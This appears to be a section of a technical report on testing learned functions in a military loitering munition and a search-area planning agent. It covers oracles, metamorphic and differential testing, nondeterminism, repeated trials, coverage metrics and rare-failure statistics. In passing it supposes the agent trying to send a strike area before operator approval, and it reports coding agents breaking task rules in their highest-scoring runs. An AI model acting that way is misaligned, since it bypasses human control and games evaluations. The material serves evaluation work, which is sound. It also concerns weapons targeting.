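Recognisers are likely to struggle with many of the same images as the people who label them. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) found that strong image features tend to produce both confident detections by algorithms and high agreement among labellers. This raises the overlap *b* above its value for independent errors, though not necessarily enough to make the score too high. SpaceNews reported that software and human analysts were each 90% accurate at locating missile sites in satellite images. In a task with two possible answers, a recogniser and labels that are each 90% accurate could agree on 80% to 100% of the images. Testers can narrow this range by checking a sample of the labels against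 better evidence, such as a close-up photograph.

Labellers also disagree about whether a picture can be identified at all. For *SatoyamaCT* (2026), two people independently labelled 1,000 night-infrared images from wildlife cameras in Japan and agreed on 77.7%. Of the 223 disagreements, 190 involved the labels "unknown" or "false detection". When both named a species, they agreed 94.8% of the time. Discarding every image marked "unknown" would leave a tester with good labels, but it would also remove the pictures most likely to cause problems.

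Experts can correct many labels, but they do not always agree. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts who reviewed images from ImageNet, a standard test collection, initially agreed on 77% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Their review suggested that nearly 20% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, compared with an earlier estimate of 6%. ImageNet has many similar categories, so the figure does not apply to a choice between "target" and "no target".

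The label can also depend on the analyst's task. *Imagery Analyst Workstation User-Interface Analysis and User-Interface Requirements Document* (Malek, Brett and colleagues, 1999) points out that an analyst listing targets may report enemy tanks, while one assessing the threat may report a column that endangers a friendly unit. Both reports can be right, so testers who combine them without noticing the different tasks will record a disagreement that does not exist.

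### Metamorphic relations

When nobody knows the right answer for an image, testers can still check whether the answers for related images are consistent. A metamorphic relation states how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when a tester alters the input in a known way. For example, a program that identifies a tank in a picture should still identify it after a tester slightly rotates or dims the picture. Another such relation is Hu and colleagues' stability requirement, which says that answers should not change when frost or blur is added.

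Suppose the testers have 1,000 unlabelled images from the field. They run the recogniser on each one, dim the image a little, and run it again. In 40 cases the answer changes. Since the right answer is the same for both versions, exactly one output in each of these pairs is wrong. The testers have found 40 errors among 2,000 outputs without using a label, so the error rate on these images is at least 2%. It may be much higher, because the check misses pairs in which both outputs are wrong.

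Other relations require the output to change. *TigAug* (2025) uses both kinds of relation to test software that detects traffic lights. The detections should stay the same when the tester adds rain or a camera effect, but should change to match when the tester moves a light or changes its colour. For the munition, testers could paste a tank into a picture of an empty field and check that the recogniser detects it. This would expose a recogniser that always outputs "no target", which would pass every stability test.

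Metamorphic relations need tolerances. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) inserts vehicles into scenes that several cars observe together, and notes that requiring exactly equal detections can cause many false alarms because the reported positions drift slightly. Testers can instead treat two detection boxes as the same if they overlap enough. The alterations also need limits, because nobody can see a tank in a sufficiently dark picture. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses six alterations, including scaling and shearing, and rotates images by no more than 5 degrees either way. It applies several at once, since a moving robot's pictures may be tilted, blurred and dark at the same time.

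Metamorphic testing finds faults. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes how Lindvall and colleagues found collisions and perception failures by varying the geometry and surroundings of simulated drone flights. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) cites an experiment in which metamorphic relations for image classifiers caught 71% of implementation bugs on average. Implementation bugs are mistakes in the code, so the figure does not show how many misclassified vehicles the method would find when the code is correct and the training data are poor.

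Metamorphic testing replaces a full test oracle with a partial one. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) therefore overstates the case when it says that the method eliminates the need for an oracle. A recogniser that reports a certain model of bus as a troop carrier at every angle and in every light satisfies all the stability relations, even though it is wrong each time. The paper does acknowledge that a system that passes every relation may still contain bugs, and that good relations require strong knowledge of the domain.

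### Differential testing

Testers can also use differential testing, in which they run the same unlabelled images through several recognisers built for the same task and investigate the disagreements. If two recognisers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. With three or more, testers can treat the majority's answer as correct, although it may be wrong.

Guerriero, in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (2020), measured how inaccurate such a vote can be. He trained a small network to read handwritten digits and tested it on 20,000 images with their labels hidden. He compared its answers with those of two other networks and counted the majority answer as correct. If all three differed, he counted the tested network's answer as correct. In each of five runs, the network failed about 800 times, but the vote registered only about 290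 failures. The estimated reliability was therefore about 98.5%, compared with a true figure of about 96% according to the hidden labels.

The vote fails when the networks make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that separately written programs can contain the same errors, a result cited in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large set of results and 60% in another. Errors were more closely matched among more accurate models, so replacing weak comparison models with strong ones may not solve the problem. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found correlated errors among image classifiers as well, though they were less widespread than among language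 models.

A yes-or-no recogniser is particularly hard to check by comparing models, because two models that are both wrong about an input always agree. If three contractors trained their recognisers on the same summer footage, all three might miss the same tank in snow, and comparing their outputs would show no disagreement.

Comparison systems are more useful if they differ in a feature that could lead them to make the same mistake. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compared separate implementations of the same training procedure and found that changing a feature the original pair shared could expose faults the pair had missed. For the munition, this suggests comparing recognisers that were trained on different footage or use different sensors before comparing different network designs. A thermal camera might show an engine's heat where a daylight camera shows only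 a dark shape.

Differential testing works better for checking whether a change has altered the system. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe CRADLE, a tool that ran 30 models on three software frameworks and found more than 100 inconsistencies. Testers could similarly compare the munition's original network with the compressed version on its onboard computer. Both may miss tanks in snow, but that doesn't matter if the testers only want to know whether compression changed the outputs. After retraining, the previous version can serve as an oracle for behavior the developers meant to leave unchanged, but not for the mistakes they meant to correct.

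### Invariants and track continuity

Software testers also use "invariant" more broadly, for any condition that must hold while a program works correctly. Barr and colleagues count invariants as partial oracles, because a violation during a test reveals incorrect behaviour.

Many useful invariants for a recogniser concern successive video frames. Suppose it reports the same tank at two points 600 metres apart within 10 seconds. The tank would have had to travel at 216 kilometres an hour or more, so something is wrong, although the fault may lie in the tracking software that joined two vehicles into one track. *DarkVesselNet* includes a similar check on the speed a ship would need to get from one reported position to the next. Changes of label are another sign of error. If one vehicle is labelled a tank for 40 frames, a bus for 5 and then a tank again, some of those labels must be wrong, and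 testers can tell this without knowing what the vehicle was.

Guerriero tested a set of rules on the same digit-reading network. Some came from the test design, in which the testers had sorted the images into low and high digits, so an answer from the wrong group had to be an error. Software extracted other rules from the training data, and another program learned patterns in the network's output that tended to accompany failures. With all the rules combined, the estimate of the network's reliability was about 92%, below the true value of about 96%, because the rules had rejected some correct answers.

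Guerriero prefers this underestimate to the majority vote's overestimate, and it is the safer error for a weapon. But his testers had partial ground truth because they knew which group each digit belonged to, and field recordings don't come sorted into groups. Automatically extracted rules are harder to defend than a rule based on a tank's top speed, because people have to check them and are not very good at it. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misjudged half of the incorrect invariants that a tool had inferred from a set of programs.

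Rules about speed and continuity do not detect an error that stays the same in every frame. A recogniser that tracks a bus smoothly but always reports it as a troop carrier satisfies all of them. The rules can also run aboard the munition as monitors during a mission, where they have the same weakness.

### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They argue that when an agent works in many steps, testers must judge its whole trajectory (the sequence of steps, tool uses and decisions that led to the result), not just whether the final output is correct.

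The agent that reads scouts' reports and proposes a search area for the munition might propose an area that contains enemy armour and no civilians. A tester who looks only at the map would pass it. A tester who reads the log would find that the agent never opened the list of hospitals and schools, so the area was free of civilians only by luck and the next one might not be. In another run, the agent might try to send the area to the munition before the operator has approved it, and fail only because the connection is down.

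The same output can also have a good or a bad cause. Richard and colleagues describe a system that reorders a commander's priorities during an operation. The new list looks the same whether the system responded properly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted. With several agents, outputs that are sound individually may not be sound together. For example, a supply plan, a strike option and a reconnaissance plan could each assume a different location for the same forces.

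Richard and colleagues match four problems with four ways of obtaining a verdict. The examples in the table apply them to the invented agent.

| Problem | Source of the verdict | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous final outputs | Written requirements or norms | The area must lie inside the unit's sector | Acceptable answers can still vary widely in meaning |
| Failures hidden along the path | Review of individual steps or the whole trajectory | A reviewer checks whether the agent read every scout's report | The labelling is costly and hard to scale |
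| No ground truth after deployment | Comparison of paired runs | Testers run the agent with and without a new map tool | The evidence is indirect and only comparative |
| Compliance with rules along the path | Automatic checks on the order of events | The agent must open the list of protected sites before it proposes an area | Testers need an explicit model of the events |

Label errors accumulate when a reviewer judges every step of a run. If the reviewer judges each step correctly 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the reviewer will record at least one fault that never happened in about 46% of faultless 20-step runs (1 − 0.97^20).

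Automatic checks on the order of events avoid this problem. The system logs each tool use, and a checker searches the log for any proposal that comes before the agent has opened the list of protected sites. The result doesn't depend on how the agent words its report, so testers can apply the same check to runs that unfold differently. The check is still a partial oracle, because an agent could open the list and ignore its contents.

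Testers can also have another language model judge the log against written criteria. Richard and colleagues cite research in which judges that gathered their own evidence were nearly as reliable as human reviewers on software tasks. But in the first expert-labelled benchmark for such judges, none performed well across all types of task. Rewording the criteria without changing their meaning can alter the verdict. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who can influence that text could therefore corrupt the test.

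A model judge may also share the agent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. A judge from a different developer is therefore the better choice, though its mistakes may still overlap with the agent's. Richard and colleagues consider model judges better suited to exploring behaviour and picking out runs that need attention than to certifying a system.

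## What it means to call a learned system nondeterministic

An oracle's verdict covers only the run it judged, so one correct output proves little if the same system might do something else on the next run. People often think learned systems are like this by nature. Marijan and Gotlieb, for example, call nondeterminism intrinsic to machine learning and say that a trained component can produce different outputs in consecutive runs on the same inputs. A reader could easily conclude from this that nobody can test a learned weapons function.

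Once engineers have frozen its weights, a munition's learned recogniser is deterministic on a given computer, because it is a fixed series of multiplications and additions. Suppose that a stored image of a bus gets a score of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly reports a target, and it will make the same mistake every time anyone runs that image on that computer. The score looks like a probability, but the software computes it without drawing anything at random.

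Marijan and Gotlieb attribute nondeterminism variously to probabilistic reasoning, to underspecified behaviour and to systems that change as they receive more data. These are different properties, and a tester has to deal with them differently. The word has at least five senses:

| Sense | What varies | Does the frozen recogniser have it? | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The program draws its output at random | No | Fix the random draws, or repeat the test many times |
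| Numerical differences | Rounding, which depends on hardware and workload | Only if the hardware, software or workload changes | Test on the fielded computer |
| Practical irreproducibility | The input, in ways that testers cannot control | Yes, in flight | Record the input and replay it |
| Change in service | The system itself, through learning or stored memory | No | Save and restore its state |
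| Unpredictability | Nothing, but people cannot work out the output in advance | Yes | Test more inputs |

### Random sampling and rounding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually draws a token at random from these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

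When a model samples its output, the random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) therefore describe the output as a deterministic function of the weights, the input, the decoding procedure, the generator's state and the numerical environment. Sampling is a design choice, and developers can switch it off.

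Language models still vary at temperature 0 because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010, so the order of addition changes the sum. Real computers keep more digits, but a neural network adds so many numbers that small differences can remain in the final result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program picks.

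*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to say that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". With routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a separate workload, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

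A recogniser running alone on the munition's computer has no other users, so its batch size need not change. An agent on a shared headquarters server may have its requests batched with other users', so its output can vary with their demand. The recogniser may still give slightly different scores on the contractor's workstation than on the munition, because fixing the order of addition on one machine does not guarantee identical results on another. This will not matter for most images, but an image that scores very close to the 0.6 threshold could be classified as a target on one machine and not on the other.

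### Practical irreproducibility

A munition flies over a parked tank and reports it, then flies the same route ten minutes later and misses the tank. The sun has moved, a gust has pushed the munition half a metre left, and the camera's electronic noise is different, so the recogniser has received a different image. The Department of Defense's February guidebook calls this practical irreproducibility. Very small changes in input can sharply change the output of some learned models, and testers may be unable to reproduce the input exactly.

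Testers can solve this by recording the camera's raw frames as well as the recogniser's reports. If testers replay the frames from the second flight on the munition's own computer, the recogniser will miss the tank again, and engineers can study why. A recording is less useful for a learned flight policy. If a repaired policy turns left where the old one turned right, the camera would see a view that isn't in the recording, so testers need a simulator or another flight.

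Live data causes a similar problem for agents. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a database entry can change between two runs even if the random seed is fixed. Testers can record every model call, tool result and retrieved document, then replay the recorded responses in place of live ones. Richard and colleagues caution that such a replay reproduces only the interactions the equipment captured, not the whole deployed system.

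### Change in service

Some learned systems continue to learn while in use. The Department of Defense's February guidebook tells testers to allow for performance that varies over time in such systems, and to recheck their worst-case as well as their average performance. If the munition adjusted its weights after each mission, last month's results would describe a different recogniser. (Deliberate retraining by the developers also changes the system, but it produces a new version that they can declare and test.)

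Stored memory can have the same effect even when the weights are frozen. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a picture of the situation at sea while officers change shifts. It passes on its own inferences along with the original observations without marking which are which, so a wrong guess can become accepted as fact within days. Because neither the model nor the software has changed, nothing in current practice prompts a new test.

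Testers could wipe the memory before every run to make runs comparable, but they would then be testing a system that nobody intends to field. They could also vary the contents of the memory while keeping the task and tools the same, and compare the results with those of a copy without memory. Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system exactly as certified, and periodically giving it a sample of the fielded system's inputs. If the two systems' outputs differ more than the twin's own outputs normally differ between runs, the accumulated memory is the likely cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the properties to evaluate in systems that retain memory. For the agent at sea, that would mean checking whether an officer who corrects Monday's guess also corrects whatever the agent later based on it.

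### Unpredictability

The February guidebook lists the unpredictability of outputs "in practice" among the main challenges of testing AI. A system can be unpredictable in this sense and still be deterministic. People can't work out in advance how the recogniser will classify a new image, although it will classify that image the same way every time. Conversely, a coin doesn't land the same way on every toss, but anyone can predict that about half of 10,000 tosses will be heads.

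Repeating a test gives testers new information about the coin but not about the recogniser. If they run one stored image 1,000 times, they learn no more than they did from the first run, and should have tested 999 other images instead. How far results on some images support conclusions about others is a separate problem that would exist even if every learned function were repeatable.

### What survives of the argument

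Nondeterministic systems can be tested, since people routinely test random processes. But testing them has practical limits, which are tightest for agents. The agent that proposes search areas, for example, might fail a certain task in 20% of runs.

A single pass is weak evidence that the agent works, because it passes any one run of the test 80% of the time. When it fails, the failure may not recur while engineers look for the cause. If their repair does nothing, the agent still has an 80% chance of passing when they rerun the failed case. They would have to require 14 passes in a row to reduce the chance of accepting a useless repair to below 5% (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044).

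For the frozen recogniser, one replay shows whether a repair fixed the failed image. But the developers may have added that image to the training data, and the new network may still fail on the next frame of the same video. Here too, the testers can't approve the repair just by rerunning the failed case. They need to test the network on new images of similar scenes.

### Repeated trials

To measure variation, testers keep the model version, settings, tools and starting memory the same, run the task *n* times and count the successes *c*. The estimated success rate is *p* = *c*/*n*, and if the runs are independent its standard error is

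√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If the agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval extends from 72% to 88%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. The calculated interval is too narrow if the runs influence one another, for example because the agent stores information from earlier runs.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictable they are on each task. One might succeed half the time on every task, while another might always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 50%, but commanders could learn which tasks to give the second agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with outcome consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task.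 The first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes another measure, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs.

Researchers also report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the probability that all of them do. With *c* successes in *m* runs of one task, the estimates are

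pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass@2 is about 98% and pass^2 about 62%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives exact sampling variances for both, so testers can say how uncertain each estimate is. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care most about pass@*k*. It is the wrong measure for a weapon that can't take back a strike on a bus.

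### Compounding over many steps

Small error rates compound when a task has many steps. Suppose the agent needs 50 steps to propose a search area, has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, and never recovers from an error. Its probability of completing the task is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
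| 99% | 90% | 60% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To complete 90% of 50-step tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

Independence between steps is a strong assumption. Richard and colleagues point out that each step of an agent's work shapes the next, so early variation carries forward. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right across many 50-step tasks. If all its errors come from the 1% of runs in which it misreads the map and then gets every step wrong, it completes 99% of its tasks. If no run contains more than one error, it completes only 50%. The same step accuracy is compatible with any completion rate in that range, and possibly a higher one if the agent can recover from errors, so testers have to measure whole runs.

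### How much language-model agents vary

None of the recent measurements comes from a weapon, and most concern agents that write code or do office work. The largest study, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), ran six coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the agent, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten supposedly identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

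An average over 500 tasks hides much of the instability on any single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents one task, to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Scores varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The agent broke the task's rules about data in 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores. A tester who ran the task three times would probably have seen no violation.

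Other agents also often fail to repeat their successes. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning and optimisation problems, one agent solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once in three runs but only 7 all three times. Of 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only 1 all three times. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent scored 0 of 28 points in one run and 19 in another.

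Studies disagree on whether better models make agents more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that look for the causes of computer faults. With the weaker of two models, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes. With the stronger model, the share of cases that agents solved in some passes but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. However, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two sets of tasks and found low consistency across them, with smaller models often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their study covers many more models, so an army should not assume that an upgrade will make its agent more consistent. They also found that agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. That would matter for the search-area agent, which must open the list of protected sites before it makes a proposal.

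### Variation in older weapons

Weapons varied from run to run long before machine learning, which is why the testers of the munition's battery time twelve flights rather than one. Sensor noise alone makes every radar return different, and conventional software can have timing faults that appear only when events coincide in a particular way.

In the 1980s the US Air Force and NASA flew an experimental F-16 with three flight-control computers that ran without a common clock. On one flight, timing differences and sensor noise made each computer register the others as failed, although the hardware was sound. *Subharmonic Aliasing and Its Effects on the AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System* (Thomas, 1987) used many simulations to study another possible effect of the unsynchronised design, a false, slower signal created by sampling the real one at intervals. The behaviour of conventional software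 can also change in service, even though the software does not learn. In 1991 the Patriot air-defence system's project office warned users that very long run times could shift the range gate, the zone in which the radar looks for its target, according to a GAO report quoted by Bill Hefley.

The older remedies of logging, simulation and repeated trials therefore also apply to learned functions. The main difference is the size and shape of the variation. Noise in a conventional missile's seeker typically moves the point of impact by an amount that engineers can describe with a standard statistical distribution. The February guidebook warns that the errors of many learned systems follow no predictable distribution, and a single different token can change an agent's plan.

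## Inferring field behaviour from a limited set of tests

Nobody can test a weapon in every condition it will meet, so testers try a sample of conditions and infer how it will behave in the rest. For most conventional hardware, physics justifies the inference.

### Smooth response and known jumps

Suppose the munition's battery lasts 43 minutes at −10 °C and 51 minutes at 10 °C. Testers would expect it to last about 47 minutes at 0 °C and wouldn't worry that it might last only 20, because engineers know that battery performance changes gradually with temperature.

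Classical experiment designs assume that a weapon's performance changes smoothly as conditions change. Testers choose a few values of each factor that matters, such as temperature, wind and launch height, and fly selected combinations. With three factors at two values each, eight combinations are enough to estimate the effect of every factor and how the factors interact. The testers then fit a surface to the results to predict performance in untested conditions. The scatter of the results at the tested points indicates how wrong the predictions could be.

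The behaviour of physical systems can also change abruptly, but engineers usually know where. According to the Department of Defense's February guidebook, the performance of aircraft and artillery shells can change rapidly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication gets sharply worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers can add test points around such values and interpolate elsewhere.

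The guidebook argues that learned models undermine this method. Their response need not be continuous between two test points, so the scatter at those points doesn't limit the error between them. Classical test designs therefore tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are. Poor performance may also occur intermittently throughout the operating envelope instead of at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will change abruptly, as aerodynamic behaviour does near Mach 1. The munition might detect a tank at 400 metres and at 600 but miss it at 510, because from there a tree's shadow falls across the turret.

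The argument is stronger for single outputs than for averages. Over hundreds of tanks in varied scenes, the detection rate at 500 metres probably lies between the rates at 400 and 600, because the oddities of individual scenes average out. The guidebook accepts that classical test designs might still describe average performance. They can miss a rare, severe failure between two test points.

### Code coverage

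Ordinary software isn't smooth either, since one mistyped digit can change what a program does in a single situation and nowhere else. Software testers compensate by looking inside the program. They measure code coverage, the share of its lines or branches that at least one test has executed. Take the munition's arming software, which follows three hand-written rules:

1. If the munition is within 200 metres of its launcher, keep the warhead safe.
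2. Otherwise, if the operator has sent the arming command, arm the warhead.
3. Otherwise, keep the warhead safe.

Suppose a programmer typed 20 instead of 200 in the first rule. The testers run two tests at 500 metres, one with the arming command and one without. Both give the right result, but the coverage tool shows that neither test triggered the first rule. If the testers add a test at 100 metres with the arming command, the warhead arms and they find the mistake. If they add one at 10 metres instead, the warhead stays safe, coverage reaches 100% and they miss the mistake. Full coverage therefore does not prove that a program is correct, but the tool is still useful for finding parts of the program that no test has exercised.

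Line coverage can't distinguish a good neural network from a useless one. The code typically repeats a short routine that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products, replaces negative sums with zero and passes the results to the next layer. Every image goes through the same lines, so a single photograph of a bus gives 100% line coverage, as would a blank image fed to a network with random weights. The difference lies in the weights, which the code treats as data. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls line and branch coverage inadequate for machine learning.

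### Neuron coverage and its successors

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring test coverage by a network's neurons instead of its code. A neuron combines its weighted inputs into one output, and it counts as activated if that output exceeds a threshold, such as 0. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. In the paper's illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, for a coverage of 62.5%. A second picture that activated two of the other three would raise it to 87.5%.

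High neuron coverage is easy to reach and is little evidence of how a network will behave in the field. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and adds that failures in unusual cases can remain even at 100% coverage.

Methods that pursued high coverage did find faults, but they also searched for inputs that would fool the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this search was the more likely reason for their success. Two experiments described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) support this. Yan and colleagues found a coverage-driven method less effective than a direct search for misleading inputs. When they retrained networks on the coverage-driven tests, the networks' quality did not rise along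 with coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that a direct search performed worse when it also aimed for high coverage.

Newer measures have a mixed record. Surprise coverage measures how fully a test set covers the range from inputs the network processes much like its training data to inputs it processes very differently. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), it correlates with finding errors, whereas measures based on neuron outputs do not. Another leading criterion measures how the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found potential flaws in the experiments behind the claim that this criterion is a better guide to the quality of a test set.

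*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these coverage criteria on language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise did, so the increase mostly reflected that an input was new. The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, they reflected how widely the inputs were spread. A tester could use them to detect when a large test set consists of near-duplicates, but not to estimate how often the munition will attack a bus.

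### How many clean trials a rare failure takes

That estimate requires counting failures. Let *p* be the probability that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle it encounters. In *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing no such attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

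| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the false engagement rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,700 in total. The recogniser that reported 3 of 1,000 civilian vehicles at the highest threshold had a measured false alarm rate of 0.3%, but the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.8%. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 per vehicle may be too high. If the munition passes 50 civilian vehicles on each flight and the risks are independent, it will attack at least one on about 5% of flights (1 − 0.999^50).

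By this arithmetic, the twelve clean flights of the battery test are compatible with a failure rate of 22%. Testers accept so few flights because they measure the time of each one, not just whether it passes. If the twelve times average 46 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, the 40-minute limit is four standard deviations below the average. If the times also follow a normal distribution, only about one battery in 30,000 would fall short. Twelve flights give only rough estimates of the average and the spread, so a careful tester would allow for more failures. The recogniser's score may look like a similar margin, but testers can't extrapolate from it in this way unless they know how the scores are distributed, including the rare extreme ones.

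### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera running at 30 frames per second records enough images for 3,000 trials in 100 seconds. But if all the images show the same bus on the same road in the same light, a recogniser that gets the first frame right will probably get the next one right too, so the testers learn almost nothing about how it performs on other buses.

A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If *n* frames come from scenes with *m* frames each, they are worth about

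*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent trials. Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation again, now the share of the variation that lies between scenes. Suppose the testers film 100 scenes with 30 frames each and *ρ* is 0.9. The 3,000 frames are then worth about 110 independent trials, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below about 2.7%, not 0.1%.

Separate scenes can also depend on one another, as when the same five buses appear in all of them. The 3/*n* bound holds only for the conditions the testers sampled, so 3,000 summer trials without a failure don't bound the failure rate in snow. The testers must also restart the count whenever the developers retrain the network, and they must use footage it wasn't trained on.

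### The same limit in ordinary software

Software engineers faced the problem of inferring field behaviour from limited tests long before they put neural networks into weapons. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered programs for uses such as aircraft control, for which the permitted probability of failure was between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for missions of 1 to 10 hours. Software doesn't wear out, and each input gives either a right or a wrong answer. But inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so failures occur as if at random and testers can treat them statistically.

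A program with a failure probability of 10^−9 per 10-hour mission fails on average once in 10^10 hours. A tester would wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli then examined two proposed shortcuts.

One way to infer field behaviour from a limited set of tests is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program dropped from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after programmers removed 23 bugs. But the last of these would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

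The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. This calculation is invalid if the failures are not independent, and Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs, found far more joint failures than would be expected from independent versions. Testers also cannot establish independence by experiment at the required level, because they would have to observe joint failures that are as rare as the system failures they want to rule out.

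Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". A false engagement rate of 1 in 1,000 is modest by this standard, and testers can establish it by experiment if they can find 3,000 independent scenes. The limit on rarer failures also applies to conventional software, but there engineers can supplement the statistics by reading the code and reasoning about it, whereas a learned function gives them much less to read.

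### Searching for the worst case

An average can conceal a systematic failure. A recogniser that is right about 98% of civilian vehicles might be wrong about every white bus at sunset, and a random sample may contain none. Using the average to predict field performance also assumes that nobody selects scenes to cause errors, but in war the enemy chooses some of them and will repeat whatever works. The Department of Defense's February guidebook therefore says that systems with learned components will typically need separate assessments of average and worst-case performance, possibly with different test methods.

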